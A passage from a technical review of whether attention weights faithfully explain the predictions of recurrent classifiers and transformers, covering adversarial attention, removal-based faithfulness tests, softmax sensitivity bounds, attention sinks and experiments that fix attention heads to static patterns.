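The small network did better with the ordinary LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. An LSTM's attention can therefore pick out informative words even when editing that attention barely changes the LSTM's predictions. However, the LSTM computes its weights after reading the whole text, so they may also contain information about its prediction. If the LSTM attends to praise only in reviews it classifies as positive, the small network can benefit from that classification.

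The adversary's results illustrate leakage. On IMDB, the adversarial LSTM had an F1 of 0.905, but the small network reached only 0.700 with the same attention weights. The attended words were poor evidence by themselves, so the LSTM's hidden states at those positions probably contained information from other words.

Tutek and Šnajder repeated the adversary experiment with regularised models. When the original model had masked-word training, an adversary had to depart further from its predictions to achieve different attention, apart from one outlier on the diabetes notes. They saw this as support for their claim of greater fragility, but hesitated to conclude much. An adversary that copies another model's predictions also copies its mistakes, which may lead it to use the same patterns in the data and so produce similar attention. And without knowing which words are relevant, one cannot tell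 whether very different attention is a second good explanation or a bad one.

### Measuring faithfulness by removing words

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, criticise both direct edits to attention and adversarial training. They argue that direct edits may create attention that no change in the input could produce, and that training an adversary changes the objective, so the result no longer describes the ordinary model. They accept Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary as a criticism of direct edits but not as a measure of faithfulness. They also write that it showed attention could not change significantly without affecting performance, a stronger claim than the F1 scores above support.

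Their own test masks the 10% of words that an importance measure ranks highest, retrains the model and recomputes the ranking. It repeats these steps until every word is masked. If the measure is faithful, performance should fall faster than when random words are masked. Recomputing the ranking matters when a text contains two equally useful words, because the second may become important only after the first is masked.

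The score is 0 if the ranking does no better than random masking, and 100 if masking the top words immediately does as much damage as masking the whole text. The table gives the scores for ordinary LSTMs. The last column shows the best of three gradient-based measures.

| Dataset | Attention | Best gradient-based measure |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 32.5 |
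| SST | 15.7 | 37.8 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 |
| bAbI 1 | 66.5 | 71.2 |
| bAbI 2 | 75.4 | 66.7 |
| bAbI 3 | 77.7 | 73.0 |

Attention was among the most faithful measures on every dataset except SST. The IMDB result fits poorly with the argument that fragility shows attention explains the prediction, because ordinary LSTMs keep most of their IMDB predictions when their attention weights are changed.

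Attention edits do great damage on Diabetes and the bAbI questions, which also have some of the highest faithfulness scores. The data could explain both results without a direct link between fragility and faithfulness. When a few words contain the answer, a model has to attend to them, and masking them does great harm. A regulariser that increases fragility on the same data may therefore not increase faithfulness.

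The test retrains the model at each step, so it evaluates a type of model on a dataset rather than one particular trained model. Applying it to tied and untied LSTMs would still test the argument's conclusion more directly than another attention edit would.

### The causal objection

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, argue that attention edits cannot establish a causal explanation. They rely on the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, in which a causal explanation must show how the outcome would have differed if its cause had been different. Changing the supposed cause must change the outcome, and the intervention must also be surgical, meaning that it holds the other relevant variables constant. They argue that attention edits fail this second condition because attention is the final part of a larger system and depends on the layers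 before it.

This objection seems too strong for the classifiers discussed here. Code can replace the attention weights and keep every hidden state fixed, so an edit isolates the direct effect of the weights on the logit. But a word can also act through other words' hidden states, so the edit does not isolate the word's effect. The objection therefore holds when people read a heat map to learn about words, as they usually do. Tying weakens it by making each state depend mostly on its own word.

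If the objection is right, neither side of the debate can show whether attention explains a prediction by editing the weights and checking whether the prediction flips. Grimsley and colleagues add that attention to unexpected words is not necessarily wrong, because it may reveal a real relationship that people had not noticed.

They recommend looking for non-causal explanations, including mathematical ones. The weighted-average identity is arguably one. If all the word-level scores are on one side of the decision boundary, the identity explains why no attention edit can flip the prediction, without tracing how the encoder produced the scores.

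### Attention to sentiment words

Tutek and Šnajder also offer evidence that does not depend on edits. Tutek measured how much attention sentiment classifiers placed on words in an opinion lexicon of about 6,800 positive and negative words. He averaged over five runs of plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs with one to three layers. His figures for each model add up to about 32, probably because they are totals for batches of 32 texts. The table converts them to the share of attention on lexicon words.

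| Model | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 25% | 26% |
| Concatenation | 34% | 38% |
| Tying (squared distance) | 38% | 46% |
| Masked-word training | 32% | 46% |

With tying, attention on these words was 51% higher on SST and 75% higher on IMDB than in the base model. The abstract of the 2022 article gives an average rise of 53.6%, which does not follow directly from these figures.

The lexicon is incomplete. Tutek counts every word outside it as neutral, although some of these words probably express opinions specific to films. The measure also ignores context, so "good" counts as positive in "not good".

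Concatenation considerably raised the share of attention on lexicon words, but the predictions of LSTMs and GRUs with concatenation were still hard to flip by editing attention weights. Attention can therefore shift towards sentiment words without making the model fragile.

Tutek and Šnajder describe this result as an improvement in plausibility, which is the better description because the lexicon records which words people associate with an opinion, not which words the model used. Attention on "dull" is attention on the hidden state at that word, which may also contain information from the rest of the review. Bastings and Filippova make the same point about attention in general. Tying should reduce the amount of context in the hidden state, but the lexicon test does not measure how much remains.

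A faithful explanation can also look implausible. If a model relies on exclamation marks to recognise positive reviews, as in the altered reviews that Herrewijnen and colleagues used, faithful attention would highlight punctuation and do badly on the lexicon test. Tutek and Šnajder (2020) blur the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility by describing faithful attention as attention that falls mostly on words a human reader would judge relevant to the task. By that description, a model that made decisions for bad reasons could never have faithful attention.

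People can also deliberately make plausible attention misleading. Bastings and Filippova cite work by Pruthi and colleagues (2020) showing that a model can be trained to produce such attention.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied language models that had been instructed not to produce a certain word. In the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.2% of the attention when the model followed the instruction and 1.1% when it did not. The paper describes attention weights as a signal of where information is routed, not a direct measure of whether the model uses it.

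### Reading the weights and protecting the prediction

Whether this fragility is a fault or a merit depends on what people want from the weights. If rounding, compression or a hardware fault may corrupt them, it is better for the prediction to stay the same. But anyone who reads the weights as an explanation needs them to affect the prediction, because a heat map of weights that make no difference explains little about the decision. Tutek and Šnajder warn that their regularised models are easier to attack, but also describe the models' attention as more faithful.

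The two aims conflict less if one considers the size of the change to the attention weights. A model that concentrates its attention on one word with a confident score tolerates small errors in the weights but still depends on attending to the right word. If all the word-level scores agree, the model tolerates any error, but corrupted weights would then produce a wrong heat map without visibly changing the prediction, so the reader would have no warning.

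Whether attention is a useful explanation also depends on who it is for. Bastings and Filippova argue that developers need faithfulness above all, because they want to know what a model does even when it differs from human intuition. Nguyen and colleagues are concerned with whether attention helps ordinary people understand and accept an output, which it may do without being faithful. Bastings and Filippova mention an experiment in which attention trained with human supervision helped people complete a task faster than random or unsupervised attention did.

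For developers, they recommend measures that follow the whole computation from the input words to the output, such as gradients or the effect of removing a word. These measures do not require the model to be fragile, so a developer could keep a model that resists attention edits and use them to explain its predictions. But Madsen and colleagues found that no such measure was consistently the most faithful, and recommend testing the available measures for each model and task.

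## Does the account hold for transformers?

The classifiers discussed so far average their hidden states once and compute the prediction from the result. Current language models are mostly transformers, which apply attention many times for each prediction. Each step still computes a weighted average, but the final logit is no longer a weighted average of word-level scores, so those scores alone don't show whether an edit to the attention weights can flip the prediction.

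### From one average to many

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, set out the structure of a typical language model. Each layer has several attention heads. At position $i$, head $h$ averages over the words up to that position:

$$o_i^{(h)} = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}^{(h)}\, V_h x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector for word $j$ as it enters the layer, $V_h$ is a learned matrix, and the product $V_h x_j$ is called a value vector. Every position has its own set of attention weights. Leaving out some normalisation steps, the layer then combines its $H$ heads and updates each position:

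$$y_i = x_i + W\,[\,o_i^{(1)};\dots;o_i^{(H)}\,], \qquad x_i' = y_i + \psi(y_i)$$

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into one logit for each word in its vocabulary, as if each word were a class.

The term $x_i$ in the first equation is a residual connection. It carries the old vector past the attention heads, so part of the logit does not depend on that layer's attention weights. The function $\psi$ is a nonlinear network, so moving twice as much attention need not have twice the effect. An edit in one layer also changes the hidden states in later layers, and therefore their attention weights, whereas an edit in the recurrent classifiers left every hidden state unchanged.

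*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) splits the logit of the predicted word into signed contributions from small components of the attention heads and feed-forward networks. Across eighteen models, the contributions against the predicted word were typically seven times as large as the net total in its favour. With so much cancellation, the effect of editing one head depends heavily on what the other components contribute.

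Within a single head, the earlier arithmetic survives. Suppose the later layers respond to the head's output only along one direction $d$, and give each word the score $r_j = d^\top V_h x_j$. Moving a mass $m$ of attention changes the head's contribution by at most $m\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})$. If those layers also responded linearly, the logit would be

$$z = R + \sum_j \alpha_j r_j ,$$

where $R$ comes from the rest of the network.

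With the term $R$, the signs of the scores no longer determine whether the prediction can flip. Suppose $R$ is −3 and the head's scores range from 2 to 4, with a weighted average of 3.5. The logit is 0.5, and moving all the attention to the lowest-scoring word lowers it to −1. The prediction flips although every score in the head is positive. If $R$ were 5 and the scores ranged from −4 to 4, no change to this head's attention weights could flip the prediction.

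### How changed scores become changed weights

When an edit in one layer changes the hidden states, the next layer computes new attention scores from them, and the softmax turns these into new weights. In *On the Regularity of Attention*, Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes (2021) proved that attention is Lipschitz continuous for bounded inputs, meaning that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input.

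Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, gives an exact value for the softmax step. Suppose each attention score may rise or fall by up to a small amount $\varepsilon$. To first order, the largest possible total change in the weights is

$$\max \sum_t |\Delta\alpha_t| = \varepsilon\,\frac{\theta(p)}{\tau}, \qquad \theta(p) = 4\max_{S}\; p(S)\,\bigl(1-p(S)\bigr).$$

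$p$ is the current set of attention weights, $S$ is any group of words, and $p(S)$ is the group's share of the attention. The temperature $\tau$ divides the scores before the softmax and is normally 1. The mass moved is half the sum of the absolute changes in the weights.

The total change is a convex function of the shifts, so in the worst case every score moves by the full $\varepsilon$. Let $S$ be the group of words whose scores rise. A word in $S$ with weight $p_i$ gains $2\varepsilon p_i(1-p(S))/\tau$, and a word outside it loses $2\varepsilon p_i\,p(S)/\tau$. The gains and the losses each add up to $2\varepsilon\,p(S)(1-p(S))/\tau$. Together they give the formula, which is largest when $S$ holds as close to half the attention as possible.

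Sensitivity therefore depends on whether the attention can be split evenly, which is different from how concentrated it is.

| Attention weights | $\theta$ |
|---|---|
| Uniform over an even number of words | 1 |
| Uniform over an odd number $L$ of words | $1 - 1/L^2$ |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 | 1 |
| One dominant word with 0.8 | 0.64 |
| One dominant word with 0.95 | 0.19 |
| All on one word (one-hot) | 0 |

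When the largest attention weight, $p_{\max}$, is at least one half, $\theta = 4p_{\max}(1-p_{\max})$. For any set of weights, $\theta$ is at least $1 - p_{\max}^2$, so moderate concentration of attention hardly reduces $\theta$.

In the ten-word text with 0.3 of the attention on the strong word, $\theta$ is 0.996. The most even split puts the strong word and three weak words, which together have 0.53 of the attention, on one side and the remaining six weak words on the other.

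The score change that reduces the logit most is different from the one that moves the most attention. Lowering the scores of the first group and raising those of the second reduces the logit by 1.26 per unit of score change. Lowering only the strong word's score and raising the other nine moves less attention but reduces the logit by 1.89 per unit. The theorem and the earlier bound on the logit together give an upper limit of $\tfrac{\theta}{2\tau}(s_{\max}-s_{\min})$ for this rate, which is 2.24 here.

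At a constant rate of 1.89, the logit of 0.85 would reach zero after a shift of 0.45, but it actually takes a shift of 0.62 because the rate falls as the strong word loses weight. If the strong word starts with 0.8 of the attention, the constant-rate estimate is too large. At the initial rate of 1.44, the prediction would flip at a shift of 2.15, but it flips at 1.73 because the softmax becomes more sensitive as the weight falls towards one half. These shifts limit the change in each score, whereas those in the earlier discussion of adversarial training limited the length of the whole vector of changes.

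Lowering the temperature magnifies differences between scores, but it also concentrates the attention, which can reduce $\theta$. At a temperature of 0.5, the strong word's weight rises from 0.30 to 0.62 and the sensitivity $\theta/\tau$ rises from 1.00 to 1.88. At 0.25, the weight rises to 0.96 but the sensitivity falls to 0.60.

Emadi also derives a bound for a whole attention layer, which separates two effects of changing the input. The change alters the value vectors, which affects the layer's output even if the attention weights stay fixed, and it alters the attention weights themselves. Only the second effect involves $\theta/\tau$. Directly replacing a head's attention weights bypasses its softmax, so $\theta$ does not affect the immediate result, but it does affect the resulting changes in later layers.

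### Sensitivity during training

Emadi measured the attention weights during three training runs of a 774-million-parameter language model on web text. Over 2,000 updates, the average normalised entropy of the weights fell from 0.987, at which they are almost uniform, to 0.726. The average largest weight rose from 0.010 to 0.174.

Finding the exact $\theta$ for a long text is impractical because it requires searching for the group of words whose total weight is closest to one half. Emadi added up the weights from the largest down, stopped at the total nearest one half, and used this group to calculate a lower bound on $\theta$. The median bound stayed at or above 0.995 in every sampled layer throughout training. This is partly expected, since a largest weight of 0.174 already guarantees a $\theta$ of at least 0.97.

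A minority of positions became much less sensitive. In the middle layer, the 5th percentile of the bound fell to between 0.26 and 0.58, depending on the run. The largest weights at these positions approached 0.9, and a weight of 0.9 gives a $\theta$ of 0.36.

These runs covered only 131 million tokens (words or pieces of words), so they describe early training. They also measured how easily the weights would move, not whether the prediction would change. Two further runs, which placed the normalisation steps differently, stopped improving early and kept almost uniform attention. Their bounds were also close to one, although the models had learned little.

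### Attention sinks and mixing

Trained language models often concentrate attention far more. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token, usually a marker for the start of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Barbero and colleagues report that the first token received almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt for Llama 3.1 405B. The share of heads that gave it an average weight above 0.8 rose with model size, from 46% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 73% in the 70-billion version and 78% in the 405-billion version.

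At positions where the sink holds more than 0.8 of the weight, $\theta$ is below 0.64, so small changes in the scores move less attention than they would in a head with diffuse attention. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vectors are much smaller than those of other tokens, so attention to it adds little to the output. A large edit that moves attention away from the sink can therefore switch on a head that was nearly inactive.

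Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a sink token with a score of 0 and splits the rest among 199 other tokens that each score +2. The head then contributes 0.2 to the logit. Uniform weights would raise this to 1.99, about ten times as much. Barbero and colleagues describe a real head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker, which acts as the sink.

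They argue that sinks prevent over-mixing, in which repeated averaging makes the vectors at different positions too similar. Over-mixing resembles leakage in recurrent encoders. If all the value vectors in a head were identical, its attention weights would not affect its output. By keeping the vectors distinct, sinks may preserve the model's dependence on where the other heads attend. This is an inference from the fact that attention takes a weighted average of value vectors, since their experiments did not edit attention weights.

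Their theoretical argument bounds how much word $i$ can influence the final vector at position $j$. They multiply the attention weights along each route from $i$ to $j$ through the layers, with an allowance for residual connections, and add up the results. A sink takes weight away from most of these routes. The calculation treats the attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out the softmax response that Emadi measures.

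One test of the argument was to change a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the hidden states when the start marker was also removed. In another experiment, on models of about 120 million parameters, removing a marker that had always come first in training reduced the share of heads with a sink from 91% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without a fixed marker formed sinks on whatever token came first, and its loss was 2.70. Removing the marker changes the input, so the higher loss does not measure fragility.

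### Replacing attention in pretrained models

In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced the attention weights in BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa with constants. For each head, they averaged the weights over many texts and used that average for every input. They kept the pretrained model frozen and trained a small classifier on its hidden states for each of six tasks.

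Replacing every head with constant attention lowered performance by an average of 8% relative to the original model, while replacing half of them usually made little difference. The models that originally performed best lost the most. Constant attention still passes information between words, which mattered on some tasks. In the smaller RoBERTa model, accuracy on SST fell from 0.91 to 0.87 with average weights and to 0.80 when the heads contributed nothing. On named-entity recognition, the F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.89 with average weights and to 0.57 when the heads contributed nothing.

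Replacing attention weights with their averages is a much milder change than making them uniform. About 90% of the constant patterns concentrated attention on each word and its neighbours, so they preserved what many heads normally do. The classifier also trained on the altered hidden states and could adapt to them. The results therefore understate how much performance a classifier would lose if its attention changed after training.

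Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, ran a more direct test on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 1,152 attention heads. They gave some heads fixed average patterns and tested the model on five tasks with no further training. They chose either the heads whose weights had the lowest variance across texts or those with the lowest average Kullback–Leibler divergence from their mean pattern. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

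| Heads replaced | Chosen by variance | Chosen by divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.4 | −3.3 |
| 20% | −1.8 | −12.1 |
| 30% | −4.8 | −12.4 |

Which heads were replaced mattered more than how much their weights changed. At 10%, the heads chosen by variance had a median divergence of 0.58 from their fixed patterns, about twice the other group's 0.30, but replacing them did much less damage. In a transformer, the amount of attention weight moved is therefore a poor guide to an edit's effect unless one also knows what the head contributes.

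One of the largest losses resembles the shift towards a single class in the recurrent models. With 20% of heads chosen by divergence, accuracy on SST fell from 88.7% to 63.1%. The number of sentences given one of the two labels rose from 479 to 721 out of 872, when the correct number was 428. Li and colleagues caution that these counts do not establish the cause.

They also trained a 124-million-parameter model and fixed a quarter of its heads at different times. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 8.2% when they fixed the heads after training. It rose by only about 0.7% when they fixed them 25% to 60% of the way through training and then continued. The recurrent classifiers showed the same contrast between imposing uniform weights late and early. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) intervenes even earlier, freezing random parameters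 for the attention scores from the start. Its models still learned to predict text well, but this does not test the effect of editing a trained model.

Some kinds of head seem much safer to alter than others. *ART* (2026) masked attention patterns in large language models and found that removing even one local pattern, which focuses on nearby words, significantly harmed the output. Removing a few nearly uniform patterns had little effect and sometimes helped. In Li and colleagues' 124-million-parameter model, the heads chosen by variance also had diffuse attention, with 19% of it on the latest 64 tokens, compared with 41% for other heads in the same layers.

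These diffuse heads probably have a $\theta$ close to one, so small score changes can easily shift their attention. Yet replacing their weights does comparatively little harm. A high $\theta$ therefore doesn't indicate a fragile prediction. The effect on the prediction also depends on how much the value vectors differ and how strongly later layers respond to the head's output.

### Edits to inputs and parameters

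Several recent studies of robustness change something other than the attention weights. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) altered the input to GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models with typing errors, random words and shuffled passages. Replacing 30% of the tokens at random raised the smallest GPT-2 model's average loss from 3.9 to 8.6, which reflects sensitivity to the input rather than fragility.

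Chan and colleagues also took individual heads' outputs from a run on the clean text and inserted them into a run on the altered text. This isolates a head better than changing the input does, but it does not isolate the head's attention weights, because the output combines them with the value vectors.

Changing the parameters is a different intervention. Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, replaced all the parameters of one layer at a time in a 135-million-parameter model with the average of the neighbouring layers' parameters. Perplexity rose more than 600-fold for one layer and fell slightly for another. Each replacement changed the feed-forward network as well as the attention weights, and the test used only ten sentences. Oskin edits individual feed-forward units to add an association that the model lacked, which tests how precisely its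 behaviour can be changed.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) comes closer to an attention edit. It modifies the attention of selected heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B to study whether the model recalls a fact or copies a false statement from the prompt. Such edits can show how a head affects one behaviour, but measuring the fragility of the whole model would require comparable edits across many heads and texts.

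### Regularisers at scale

No published experiment appears to show that a regulariser changes how easily attention edits flip a large language model's predictions. The nearest candidate is JaSMin, which Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues designed to limit the sensitivity of attention layers (*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, 2025). JaSMin penalises the norm of the softmax Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each attention weight changes with each score. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) presents JaSMin as a way to make transformers more robust by limiting how strongly their outputs respond to small input changes.

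JaSMin's penalty uses a different norm from Emadi's theorem, and the two can give very different values. JaSMin measures changes in the scores and weights by their Euclidean length. For uniform attention over 1,000 words, JaSMin's norm is 0.001, while $\theta$ is at its maximum of 1. A model could therefore reduce the penalty by spreading its attention evenly or by putting nearly all of it on one word, but spreading it would leave the weights highly sensitive when every score can shift at once.

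Neither change would make a head's value vectors agree, and agreement between these vectors is what protects the head when someone replaces its attention weights. JaSMin could still reduce the knock-on changes in later layers. Testing JaSMin against attention edits would require making the same edits in models trained with and without the penalty.

Evidence from regularising recurrent models does not transfer easily to transformers. BERT was trained to predict masked words, which usually made LSTMs easier to flip, yet Hassid and colleagues replaced half its attention patterns with little loss in performance. These results do not contradict each other, because Hassid and colleagues made milder edits and their classifiers could adapt. But the results give no reason to expect masked-word training to make a transformer fragile. Tying would also work differently in a transformer, because residual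 connections already carry each word's vector forward while attention adds information from other words.

Training can at least adapt a larger model to particular attention weights. Li and colleagues fixed a quarter of the heads halfway through training a model with about a billion parameters, and its final perplexity was 0.5% higher than with ordinary attention. They did not edit the finished model further, so its tolerance for other attention patterns is unknown.
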